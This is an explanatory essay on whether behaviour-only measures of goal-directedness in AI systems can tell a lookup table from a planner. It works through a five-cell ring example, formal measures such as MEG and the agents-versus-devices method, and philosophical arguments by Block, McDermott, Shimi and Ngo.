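# Lookup tables, planners and the limits of measuring agency from behaviour

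## A table and a planner that act alike

Agency is the capacity to act in pursuit of goals. People attribute it to one another, to most animals and sometimes to machines. Researchers in AI safety want to measure it because many of the harms they worry about would come from a system that competently pursues a goal nobody meant it to have. They usually try to measure goal-directedness, the degree to which the pursuit of some goal explains a system's actions.

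Some definitions of goal-directedness depend only on what a system does. Others, as *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes, put more weight on structure, such as whether the system contains a "goal-slot" that it optimizes for directly. In ordinary cases the choice of definition hardly matters. For example, a chess program that searches through future positions also plays as if it wants to win. The choice matters more when a system has the behaviour but lacks the structure, and the simplest such system is a stored list of the right actions. A measure of agency has to compare this list with a program that works out the same actions afresh each time. It is not obvious that the two should score equally, or that anyone observing only their behaviour could justify scoring them differently.

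### Five cells and two programs

Five cells, numbered 0 to 4, form a ring. An agent starts in cell 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. At each step it moves one cell up (+) or down (-), and a step up from cell 4 leads to cell 0. The agent stops when it reaches the goal, cell 0.

The standard description of such an environment is a Markov decision process. It has four parts:

- a set of states, the situations the environment can be in (here the five cells);
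- a set of actions (here + and -);
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone, whatever happened earlier;
- a reward, a number for each step that marks how good the step was.

On the ring, the rule involves no chance. From any cell s other than 0, + leads to s + 1 and - leads to s - 1, counting modulo 5. A reward of -1 per step makes the shortest route to cell 0 best. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s, usually written π(a | s), regardless of how that probability is produced.

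The first program is a lookup table, a policy that stores one entry for each input. Its four entries are "-" for cells 1 and 2 and "+" for cells 3 and 4. The program takes the number of the current cell, looks up the entry and moves accordingly. It stores no information about where the goal is or what a step up does.

The second program is a planner, which at decision time uses a model to predict what actions lead to and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. This planner stores a map of the ring with eight entries, one for each action in each of the cells 1 to 4 (for example, from cell 1, + leads to 2 and - leads to 0), and marks cell 0 as the goal. The map is a world model, meaning stored information about how actions change the environment, which a program can use to predict outcomes. Before every move, the planner runs a breadth-first search, which examines all the cells one step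 away, then all those two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. It then takes the first action on the route it has found.

Suppose both programs start in cell 2. The table program reads entry 2, which is -, and moves to cell 1. It then reads entry 1, which is also -, and moves to cell 0. It does no computation beyond these two readings.

The planner looks up both actions from cell 2 and gets cells 3 and 1, neither of which is the goal. It then looks up both actions from cell 3, where + leads to cell 4 and - leads back to cell 2. Next it tries cell 1, where + leads back to cell 2 and - leads to cell 0, the goal. The route from 2 to 1 to 0 begins with -, so the planner steps down. In cell 1 it discards the old search and starts a new one, which finds cell 0 at the second lookup, and it steps down again. In total, the planner uses eight lookups to produce the same two moves as the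 table.

The other starting cells give the same result. In the last column below, the search tries + before - and stops as soon as it reaches cell 0.

| Current cell | Table entry | Route found by search | Planner's action | Map lookups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | - | 1, 0 | - | 2 |
| 2 | - | 2, 1, 0 | - | 6 |
| 3 | + | 3, 4, 0 | + | 3 |
| 4 | + | 4, 0 | + | 1 |

On a ring with an odd number of cells, one way round to the goal is always shorter than the other, so there are no ties that the two programs could break differently. Both programs therefore have the same policy, with π(- | 1) = π(- | 2) = 1 and π(+ | 3) = π(+ | 4) = 1.

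The chapter *Intelligent Agents* in Russell and Norvig's textbook distinguishes the agent function, an abstract mapping from everything an agent has perceived to an action, from the agent program, the implementation that runs on a machine. An experimenter can in principle write out any agent's function as a table without seeing its program, by trying every sequence of inputs and noting the response. The four entries of the ring's table therefore describe the planner as well as they describe the table program, but only the table program chooses its actions by looking them up.

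The one-line rule "below 3 step down, otherwise step up" implements the same policy with no table entries and no search. The planner also contains a table, which is its map. Unlike the lookup table, the map records where actions lead, so the planner still has to compute which action to take.

Internal search means generating candidate actions or plans, predicting their outcomes and comparing them, all inside the system. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented within it. They state explicitly that being an optimizer depends on a system's internal structure, not its input-output behaviour. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without running any optimization,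 because the person who designed it did the optimizing beforehand.

The ring's table could have this kind of history if someone ran the planner once from each cell, wrote down the four answers and deleted the planner. Search would then explain why the entries are good, but the table program would not search when it moves. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the planner is an optimizer and the table is not, although no one could tell which is which by watching them move on the ring.

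### Attributing goals because it predicts

The best-known argument for judging by behaviour comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. To take what he calls the intentional stance towards a thing is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to further those goals. The main alternative is the physical stance, which predicts from the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. Attributing goals is justified, on this view, when it predicts behaviour. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, goes further and holds that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs, and his *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) adds that such a system qualifies "whatever its innards". He does require the attribution to add predictive power. Saying that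 a lectern wants to stay where it is adds none, because everybody already knew that it would stay put. The ring example meets this condition more easily, because assuming that the agent wants to reach cell 0 and knows the layout predicts all four actions, for the table as much as for the planner. Dennett also thinks that rich and versatile behaviour severely constrains what can be inside a system, but a walk round five cells is far from rich.

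Formal measures of agency quantify this idea. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) computes the probability that a system is an agent "based only on its behaviour", by comparing descriptions of the system as pursuing a goal with descriptions of it as a direct mapping from inputs to outputs. Under this measure, a system that does no search can count as an agent. One of the paper's examples is the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which plays at a high level even without the tree search that normally accompanies it. A mechanical description of this network would be mostly a long list of arbitrary-looking weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett and defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a score for how much better than chance a goal predicts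 a policy's actions. Both measures depend only on the policy and the environment, not on how the policy is implemented.

### Three grades of agreement

"The two programs behave identically" can mean at least three things, and the arguments about tables and planners depend on which meaning is intended.

The weakest kind of agreement is agreement on the states visited. If every run on the ring began in cell 1 or cell 2, the planner would make exactly the same moves as a crude program that always steps down, and neither would ever enter cells 3 and 4. Starting from cell 3, however, the planner goes 3, 4, 0 and the crude program goes 3, 2, 1, 0. Hubinger and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent trains in mazes where every door is red. Its training record fits "go to the door" and "go to the red thing" equally well, and telling them apart would take a maze with blue doors and other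 red objects. The two candidates in the maze differ in their goal, while those on the ring differ in their machinery, but the gap in the evidence is the same. Scores based only on behaviour also have this limit. MacDermott and colleagues point out that MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour "on distribution", that is, over the situations the policy actually meets.

Agreement on all states of the environment is stronger than agreement on visited states, because it includes any states that neither program would reach if left to itself. The ring's table and planner agree in this stronger sense, which anyone can check by placing each program in each of the four cells. Because the starting cell is random, enough ordinary runs will also check it. A tester who knows only that two programs agree on visited states can look for an unvisited state where they differ, but once the programs agree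 on all states, no further run in the same environment will reveal a difference.

The strongest kind of agreement is agreement on all possible inputs, which depends on what counts as an input. If the two programs can only ever receive the cell numbers 1 to 4, the ring's table and planner also agree on all possible inputs. If an input can also include a new map or a different goal cell, a planner built to accept it can use that information, but the table cannot.

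The forum post *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* argues that, in general, no finite set of observed inputs and outputs can exclude a table, because a table can copy any finite record. But if the possible inputs outnumber the entries in a finite table, there is at least one input on which a plain table fails to return what a program that computes the function would return, however long the two have agreed. This argument doesn't apply when the table can hold every possible input, as it can for the ring. In the discussion under the post, its author accepts that not much of a distinction then remains, beyond the fact that the algorithms are different.

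In the same discussion, a commenter asked about a table that first reduces its input to fit its own length. The plain ring table has no entry for 7, but a version that first reduces the number modulo 5 reads entry 2 and steps down, as it would for 12 or 5,002. This version can handle unlimited inputs because it uses a fact about rings to calculate which entry to look up. The post's author treats such programs as hybrids, which seems right, and another participant remarked that nearly all real programs mix algorithm and lookup. The pure table and the pure planner are best thought of as the two ends of a range.

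### Why small grids make the problem sharp

All this would be a curiosity if researchers tested agency measures in environments too big to tabulate. Mostly they have used small grids.

Orseau and colleagues used a simulated grid in which a triangle moves in four directions among walls and four coloured balloons. They used their method to judge whether the triangle was heading for a balloon or only reacting to what was in front of it. They wrote the reacting systems as tables with 24 entries each, one for every combination of the six kinds of cell the triangle might face and the four directions it might last have moved in. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top row and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent towards it. A table for CliffWorld needs at most 40 entries, one for each square.

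More recent work on language models also uses grids. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares a model's moves with an optimal policy from A* search, a standard route-finding algorithm. The 300 grids come in five sizes, from 7 to 15 cells on a side, and six wall densities, with ten random grids for each combination. A table with an entry for every cell of every grid would have at most 38,700 entries. The behavioural half of the evaluation compares only actions, so a program that just looked up each move in such a table could match the optimal policy perfectly. The paper also examines the model's internal representations, which is one way to investigate what can't be determined from its moves alone.

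The experiments use small grids because judging whether actions fit a goal requires knowing what pursuing that goal would look like, and that means solving the environment. Orseau and colleagues do this separately for each candidate goal before they score anything, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that computing MEG may become intractable in high-dimensional settings. But when an environment is small enough to solve exactly, state by state, the solution can be written as a complete lookup table that lists the best action for each state. A researcher who computes the standard for goal-directed behaviour has therefore already built a system that meets it without planning.

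In large environments, a complete lookup table can't match a planner's behaviour because it would be too big to store. According to Russell and Norvig's chapter, a full table for chess would have at least 10^150 entries, while the observable universe has fewer than 10^80 atoms. An observer can therefore rule out that a strong chess program is reading its moves from a complete table. On the ring, however, the complete table takes only four bits.

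## Why behaviour-only scores cannot separate them

A behaviour-only measure is a score F(π, E) that depends only on the policy π and the environment E. The table and the planner have the same policy and move on the same ring, so F must give them the same score. This proof uses no fact about goals or agency, so no improvement to the formula for F can separate the two programs.

Collecting more data doesn't help either, if the observer doesn't know π and can only record runs. The probability of recording a particular run is the probability of its starting cell, times π(a | s) for each move, times the probability that the environment responds as it did. These factors are the same for the table and the planner, so every possible recording is equally likely under both. An observer who initially considers the two programs equally likely should still do so after a million runs.

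The proof covers only measures whose sole inputs are the policy and the environment, and papers don't always make clear whether their measures meet this condition. The published measures also compare behaviour with different things, which can make some seem better able than others to tell a lookup table from a planner.

### A goal against chance

MEG measures how much better than chance a goal predicts a policy's actions, which requires a model of what an agent with that goal would do. MacDermott and colleagues allow for every level of competence, because if they assumed the agent always acted optimally, a single mistake would rule the goal out. They express the goal as a utility function, which gives a number for how good each outcome is, and collect the attainable utilities, meaning every average utility u that some policy achieves. For each u, they pick the policy that achieves exactly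 u and is otherwise as random as possible (the one with maximum entropy), so that they assume nothing about the agent beyond how well it does.

In a Markov decision process there is exactly one such policy for each u, and it has what the paper calls a soft-optimal form:

πᵦ(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), summing over all actions a′

Q(s, a) is a softened version of the expected utility of taking action a in state s. The algorithm computes it backwards from the last step. At each earlier step, Q is the utility of the current state plus the average, over possible next states, of (1/β) ln Σ exp(β Q) for the actions available there. When the rationality parameter β is 0, all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the policy concentrates on the best one. A negative β describes an agent that does worse than chance, so a policy that reliably avoids a goal can score as high as one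 that reliably reaches it.

MEG is the accuracy of the best-fitting policy of this kind, minus the accuracy of a uniform guess:

MEG(π) = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln πᵦ(a | s) − ln(1/k) ) ]

Here k is the number of actions, the sum is over the agent's decisions, and E is the average over the runs that π produces. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the formula with a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. If the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best fit is β = ln 2, which predicts that same 80%. The average log-probability of this prediction is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, which is the maximum for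 a single two-way choice.

For scoring, each run on the ring lasts two moves, with a utility of 1 if the agent ends in cell 0 and 0 otherwise. (The earlier reward of -1 per step would need longer runs, because both directions out of cell 2 give the same total reward over two moves.) The agent can succeed from cell 2 only by stepping down twice, and from cell 3 only by stepping up twice, so the goal predicts both moves. From cells 1 and 4, one move is enough. The agent then stays in cell 0 whatever it chooses next, so the goal predicts that second choice no better than a coin toss does, and the choice adds nothing to the score.

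With two moves left, the soft-optimal policy steps down from cell 2 with probability (e^β + 1) / (e^β + 3). This is one half at β = 0 and 0.81 at β = 2, and approaches 1 as β grows. Neither program makes a wrong move, so larger values of β always fit better. Averaged over the four starting cells, the score is 0.51 at β = 1, 0.95 at β = 3 and 1.03 at β = 5. The limit is 1.5 ln 2, or about 1.04 nats, because half the runs contain one move that the goal predicts and half contain two. Both programs get this score because the calculation uses only their moves.

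MEG does separate policies that differ. The crude program that always steps down reaches cell 0 from half the starting cells, while random moves reach it three times in eight. The program's best fit is β = 0.55, and it scores only 0.035 nats.

The paper's experiments in CliffWorld show the same pattern. An optimal policy for a goal one square long scored 37.8, and one for a goal four squares long scored 18.9. MacDermott and colleagues explain that when more policies do well at a task, doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate optimization. In another experiment they mixed random moves into a policy, and its score fell from 2.4 to 0.20 as the setting for random moves rose from 0.1 to 0.5. A high score in these experiments is evidence against luck but not against stored answers, because a table of optimal moves doesn't succeed by luck.

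The algorithm that produces these numbers takes an environment and a policy as input. It uses the policy twice, to calculate the policy's average utility and the probability of its actions under πᵦ. In CliffWorld, the policy is an array with a row of action probabilities for each square, so scoring a planner there means scoring the table of its choices.

When the goal is unknown, a second version of MEG searches a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the policy. The score still depends only on the policy and the environment, so a lookup table and a planner with the same policy still tie. MacDermott and colleagues warn against making the class too permissive. If utility functions can refer to the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy counts as perfectly goal-directed, because some utility function rewards exactly the actions it takes. On the ring, all 16 possible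 tables would then get the maximum score, including those that never reach cell 0.

### A goal against a table of reactions

If the trouble is that MEG compares a goal only with chance, an obvious remedy is to compare it with a table. *Agents and Devices* does this. Orseau and colleagues set a family of device explanations, such as tables of reactions, against a family of agent explanations, each of which assumes that the system mostly takes the best actions for some goal. Each family predicts the record by averaging over its members, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand. Call the resulting probabilities D for devices and A for agents. With even prior odds, Bayes' rule gives

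P(agent | record) = A / (A + D)

The observer supplies the agent family's planning by solving the environment for each goal in advance, and then only has to infer which goal the system has and how often it errs. With the device family, the observer has to learn a separate reaction for every context.

In the grid with four balloons, the method gave sensible results. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device family predicted its moves better by a factor of more than a hundred million. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent family predicted better by a factor of about 900. The method still classified an inefficient triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough.

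"Agent" and "device" name two ways of describing a record, not two kinds of program. In these experiments the experimenter could dictate the triangle's moves, so a sequence could be labelled "agent" even if no program had planned it. The formula's inputs are the record and the environment, and a table and a planner with the same policy produce the same records with the same probabilities. Including tables in the device family doesn't change this. If the ring's table is labelled "agent", that means a goal describes its moves concisely.

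Even this verdict is weak on the ring. In a version of the comparison without errors, the devices are the 16 possible tables and the agents are perfect planners, one for each of the five cells as a goal. Once a program has moved from all four starting cells, only one table and one goal still fit. D is then 1/16 and A is 1/5, so the probability of "agent" is 16/21, or about 0.76. Watching for longer doesn't change this, because further runs only repeat the same four moves. The description length of the table is four bits and that of the goal is about 2.3, so the goal saves less than two bits. The balloon grid has 4^24 possible tables and four goals, so specifying a table there takes 48 bits and specifying a goal takes two.

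*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to Orseau and colleagues' compression method. When a system has only a few possible behaviours, its policy already has a very short description, so a goal can't compress it much further. With a single two-way choice and two possible goals, the goal saves nothing. The method also considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water, so the method might classify it as an agent. The paper instead defines agents as systems that would adapt if their actions had different effects.

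Enlarging the device family doesn't help. Orseau and colleagues discuss an idealized version in which the devices include every computable program, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. A planner is a computable program, so it also counts as a device. Describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of an interpreter, a program that turns a stated goal into actions, so the agent explanation's advantage can never exceed this fixed amount. They also suggest penalizing programs that take a long time to run, which weakens this limit. But that penalty applies to the programs in the observer's calculation, regardless of which program actually chooses the actions.

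Measures based on complexity have the same limitation. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* summarizes a proposal by the researcher Vanessa Kosoy to look for a utility function that is much simpler to specify than any policy that does at least as well by it. The complexity of a policy is the length of the shortest program that implements it, regardless of which program the system actually runs. For the ring, that shortest program could be something like "below 3 step down, otherwise step up", and it is the same for the table and the planner.

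### Allowing for ability

Another criticism of MEG and similar scores is that they confuse wanting with being able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use the abilities it has towards a given goal. If R is average performance and c stands for the system's relevant abilities, then

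GD = (R(system) − R(random)) / (R(best possible with c) − R(random))

A system that makes full use of limited abilities scores 1 even if it does the task badly, and a system that acts at random scores 0.

The difficulty is finding c. Everitt and colleagues used tasks that divide into parts. In one, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower of two blocks, and it could first measure the blocks any number of times with a noisy instrument. In a separate test, it only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers used the errors from that test to simulate a model that measured just as carefully during the tower task and then chose the best pair. They compared the simulated result with what the model built.

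All eight models tested in March and April 2025 measured less when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and went ahead without doing so. No model was fully goal-directed on this task, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. The goal-directedness score also differed from plain performance. No model was perfect at a task that required planning two towers and building them despite disturbances, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high because they built about as well as when building was the whole task.

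Everitt and colleagues infer abilities from performance on the smaller tasks, so this measure also depends only on behaviour. Two systems that behave alike on the whole task and on all its parts get the same c and the same score. On the ring, random moves succeed three times in eight. If c allows perfect play, the table and the planner both score (1 − 3/8) / (1 − 3/8) = 1, and the program that always steps down scores 0.2.

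The smaller tasks add inputs that could reveal a difference. Suppose one task is to name the cell reached by stepping up from cell 3. The planner could be modified to answer from its map, but the table contains nothing it could use to answer. The table would then seem to lack the ability the task requires, and its predicted best performance would fall towards chance. But it still reaches the goal every time, so its score would rise far above 1. Everitt and colleagues treat a score above 1 as a sign that the tester has misjudged the system's abilities, so the result would count as a measurement error, not as evidence that the table is less goal-directed than the planner.

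They acknowledge a related problem with another of their measures, which counts how many times a model chooses to measure a block. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output, which can look like persistence. They write that the count "doesn't distinguish between habitual and deliberate behavior".

### A measure that is behavioural in some experiments

Researchers disagree about whether the measure in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* is behavioural. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, treat it as mechanistic, meaning that it examines a system's internals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites it as an example of behavioural evaluation. The original paper says that its method focuses on the internals of a policy, but also that its definition is agnostic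 about internal structure.

The definition compares two ways of producing a policy. The first draws a policy at random. The second draws a reward function at random and then finds a near-optimal policy for it. A policy's goal-directedness is its probability under the second procedure divided by its probability under the first. A stricter variant favours policies that are near-optimal for sparse rewards, which are zero almost everywhere, because earning them takes more foresight. Enumerating all reward functions is impractical, so Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera train a classifier to guess which procedure produced a given policy. If it assigns probability p to the more goal-directed procedure, the score is p / (1 − p).

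By this definition the score depends only on the policy and the environment, so a lookup table and a planner with the same policy get the same score in the same environment. The first experiments fit this definition. They used 10,000 small, randomly generated environments, each with ten states and four actions. The classifier received facts about each policy, such as how often it stays in the same state and how many other states it could move to from the states it visits.

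The next experiment, which used a simulated task called Taxi in which a cab collects and delivers a passenger, came close to directly testing a table against a planner. Xu and Rivera trained Q-tables, which store an estimated value for each of six actions in each of 500 states, and selected the action with the highest value. They also produced policies by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations before each choice, using 1,000 iterations and the Q-tables as a guide. They expected the search policies to count as more goal-directed. The classifiers rated the two groups roughly alike, with somewhat less confidence about the search policies.

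Xu and Rivera suggest that the classifiers generalized badly to policies made by search, and they call these tests inconclusive. A simpler reason not to expect search itself to raise the ratings is that the classifiers received only the finished policies, so search could change a rating only by changing some of the actions.

For language models, they did use internals. They trained versions of Llama 2 with feedback on every token (a word or piece of a word) or on just one random token per text, as stand-ins for dense and sparse rewards. They then trained a classifier on the models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. The classifier ranked models trained on a different set of problems in the expected order, from sparsest to densest feedback. A policy doesn't determine activations, so the proof doesn't cover this version, which could in principle give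 a table and a planner different scores. But the classifier detects the kind of feedback a model had in training, which measures goal-directedness only if sparser feedback makes a language model more goal-directed. The experiment assumes this by analogy with rewards. Rajcic and Søgaard's label therefore fits the language-model experiment, while the other experiments are behavioural.

### Which assumptions could go

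The tie depends on keeping the environment fixed. If someone alters the ring and the two programs then move differently, a behaviour-only score for the altered ring can separate them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) explains in general terms why a difference can stay hidden until then. Two internal models of the world can both fit everything observed so far and still lead to opposite decisions once an experimenter intervenes, and an observer cannot know beforehand which one the system uses.

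MacDermott and colleagues regard this as the main drawback of MEG. Because MEG averages over the situations a policy meets, two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores if they differ in the starting state and so visit different places. They suggest that interventions might separate true goals, which keep predicting behaviour when circumstances change, from spurious ones that only happened to fit. They leave an interventional version of MEG to future work. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, an observer who can design environments can in principle identify an agent's goal, provided that the agent is an optimal utility maximizer that generalizes perfectly. Even then, two such agents with the same goal could compute their actions in different ways.

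An evaluator could also keep the environment and measure more than outputs. In cell 2, the planner makes six map lookups before it moves, while using the table takes one read. Response times might reveal this difference, because a policy specifies the probabilities of actions but not how long they take. Timing is weak evidence, however, since anyone could add a delay to the table.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues more broadly that behaviour is an inadequate basis for judging agency, because external constraints can stop a system from doing what it otherwise could, and systems that behave alike can differ greatly inside. To illustrate the second point, it describes a kind of agent designed to explore a wide range of actions, which can perform as well as one that maximizes reward but behaves far more variably.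 Because their policies differ, MEG could give the two agents different scores, so they aren't a case of the tie. The ring's programs are a better example, because they match in every action as well as in performance.

MacDermott and colleagues hope to extend MEG with utility functions that take a neural network's hidden states as input, so that the score reflects "more than just the system's behaviour". Two programs that make the same moves but have different internal states could then score differently. Their warning about utilities over actions seems to apply here too. If a hidden state already encodes the network's next action, a sufficiently flexible utility function over hidden states could make almost any network look perfectly goal-directed.

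Finally, an investigator may be able to read the code. On the ring, this is enough to tell the two programs apart, because one contains a map and a search procedure and the other contains four entries. Trained neural networks don't come with labelled parts. MacDermott and colleagues thought that reverse-engineering a network's algorithm might show which variables it is directed towards, in a way that would still hold if circumstances changed. In 2024 they considered this work to be at an early stage and behavioural measures more tractable.

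Rajcic and Søgaard are more pessimistic, because systems can pursue the same goal by radically different means, so there may be no common internal sign for a probe to find. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. The test is narrow, since the classifiers were given only the raw weights and not what the networks computed while doing the task. It does show that researchers can have a program's complete specification and still be unable to tell what the program does.

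## Should equal behaviour mean equal agency?

Whether the ring's two programs should tie depends on what the score is supposed to measure. The tie is correct if goal-directedness is a pattern in behaviour, but an error if it is a kind of processing. Philosophers had much the same argument about intelligence decades before AI safety researchers had it about goals, and their main example was also a lookup table.

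### A machine that stores every conversation

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argues against the view that being intelligent is just having the capacity to behave in certain ways. The view owes much to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block first revises this view so that it doesn't fail for trivial reasons. Judges can be gullible. The early chatbot ELIZA briefly fooled people by spotting words such as "father" and returning stock replies. Block therefore drops the judge and requires sensible replies to anything anyone might type. Intelligent beings can also be paralysed or pretend to be stupid, so he requires only the capacity to reply sensibly.

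He then describes a machine that has this capacity. A person can type only a finite number of strings of sentences in an hour. A very large team of programmers could in principle go through them all and keep those that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the person answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues like this for the full hour.

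The ring's table works the same way on a tiny scale. Its entries can be shorter because the right move depends only on the current cell, while a sensible reply depends on everything said so far.

According to Block, this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and all the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers. If he is right, two systems can behave identically in every possible circumstance although only one of them is intelligent, because they process information differently. Block calls this doctrine psychologism.

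Psychologism doesn't require intelligent beings to work the way people do. Block imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals but turn out to have quite different psychological mechanisms, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. The doctrine rules out at least one kind of processing, but it doesn't rule out the others. A machine that its designers had equipped to learn and solve problems would have intelligence of its own, so Block isn't objecting to the conversation machine because people built it. He says that if a cosmic accident produced a copy of it without any programmers, the copy would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would still be of the most elementary sort. By this reasoning, it makes no difference whether someone copied the ring's table from a planner or wrote it by chance, because only what the program does when it moves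 matters.

Block argues that the ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for performances that mislead. This is his answer to critics who would say he has changed the meaning of "intelligent". He gives the example of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. Anyone who learned of this method would stop taking the games as evidence of Jones's intelligence.

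He also considers the objection that nobody could build the machine because, by his own rough estimate, it would have to store 10^1500 conversations. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the view he is attacking defines what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

Dennett, whose intentional stance underlies many behavioural measures, suggested to Block that the definition should also require the system to produce its sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search. In such an explosion, each extra step of a task multiplies the resources needed. Block replied that this concedes his point, because it is a condition on internal processing. He also found it ambiguous. A cleverly compressed table might qualify if the system only has to postpone the explosion until the test is over, but human beings might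 not qualify if the system has to avoid the explosion altogether. Block reports that Dennett accepted the amended definition, so Dennett did not think that behaviour was all that mattered, at least for intelligence.

This doesn't settle how to score the ring's programs. Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, and he says his machine lacks the necessary "richness" of processing, though he admits he can't say much about what richness is. A breadth-first search over eight map entries is hardly rich either, so he would presumably call both programs unintelligent. If his argument works, it shows that a property can depend on processing even when behaviour is held fixed. Whether goal-directedness is such a property needs a separate argument.

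### Compiling a mind into a table

Drew McDermott (2013) says in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that almost everyone who hears Block's argument accepts it, but he thinks they are picturing the wrong thing. Two philosophers he discusses compare the machine to someone who can find square roots only by looking them up, and so doesn't fully understand what a square root is. But there is no such person inside the machine. McDermott thinks we should compare a person with the whole table, not with the small routine that searches it.

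McDermott also denies that the table could come from Block's team of programmers. If an actor answers the judge live, pretending to be Aunt Bertha, that is plainly cheating. If a crowd of actors instead records a reply to every sentence the judge might type next, and the system plays back the one that fits, the judge is still talking to actors, with a short delay. The crowd could work two exchanges ahead, then three, and eventually record the whole hour in advance, and McDermott sees no point at which the cheating stops. Block had compared his machine to a two-way radio but argued that they differ because the judge's questions never reach the people who thought up the machine's answers, a difference McDermott regards as only a longer delay.

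He proposes to make the table by compiling a program instead. Suppose that cognitive science produces a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind well enough to pass the test. The program runs a loop in which it reads the judge's sentence, works out a reply from its stored beliefs, updates the beliefs and starts again. Because the possible sentences are finite in number and the test lasts an hour, an automatic optimizer can rewrite the program in stages:

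- It creates a separate branch for each sentence the judge might type first.
- Within each branch, the sentence and the stored beliefs are now known, so the optimizer computes the reply and the updated beliefs in advance.
- It repeats the process for the judge's second sentence, then the third, until the hour would be over.
- By then every effect that the beliefs could have on the conversation is written into some branch, so it deletes them.

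The result is a huge list of if-statements equivalent to Block's table. The optimizer can also preserve the timing. Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so McDermott's table stores a typing time for every character. No actors took part, every step was mechanical, and the program's behaviour never changed. McDermott asks at which step the program stopped being intelligent. He finds no plausible answer and concludes that anyone who attributes mental states to the original program should attribute them to the table too.

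The optimizer can carry out the whole procedure on the ring. It first writes one branch for each of the four cells, each containing a search. In the branch for cell 4, the search is a single map lookup, which the optimizer performs in advance and replaces with "+". It then does the same for the two lookups from cell 1, the three from cell 3 and the six from cell 2. After these twelve lookups no branch uses the map, so the optimizer deletes it, leaving the ring's table. All the intermediate programs have the same policy.

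McDermott's question has an answer here. The program plans less and less as the optimizer proceeds, and not at all after the twelfth lookup. A series of small changes with no obvious stopping point can still end in something different from what it started with, just as plucking a man's hairs one at a time eventually leaves him bald. The compiling argument therefore can't show that the table plans or contains a world model. The argument is stronger for intelligence and belief, because nobody knows what to count for those in the way one can count map lookups for planning. Even there, it depends on McDermott's stated premise that a computational model could capture everything about a mind except conscious experience.

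### Goal-directedness as a property of behaviour

The alignment researcher Adam Shimi gave the most direct defence in AI safety of the view that equal behaviour means equal agency. He argued in a forum post that two systems are equally goal-directed if their complete behaviour is the same in every environment, even if one contains a big lookup table and the other a homunculus (a little person inside who makes the decisions).

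Shimi argued that researchers ask whether an AI system is goal-directed because they want to predict how safe it will be and how well it will compete with other systems. Both depend only on what the system does. If two systems could be equally safe and competitive but differ in goal-directedness, he reasoned, then goal-directedness would not predict these properties as it should. He thought researchers should not define goal-directedness by a system's internals. They should still use the internals to compute how goal-directed a system is, in his view, because nobody can observe its complete behaviour and the source code may be all they have.

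Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, replied that goal-directedness is only one of the things that determine safety. He compared it to anger. Knowing that people are angry helps to predict whether they are safe to be around, but two equally angry people may not be equally dangerous, because one may be tired and go to bed instead of starting a fight. Ngo added that defining anger by behaviour would go badly, since people can pretend to be angry, and real anger often shows only in what they imagine doing. Shimi conceded that his argument probably failed, but he still wanted systems that behave the same to get the same score.

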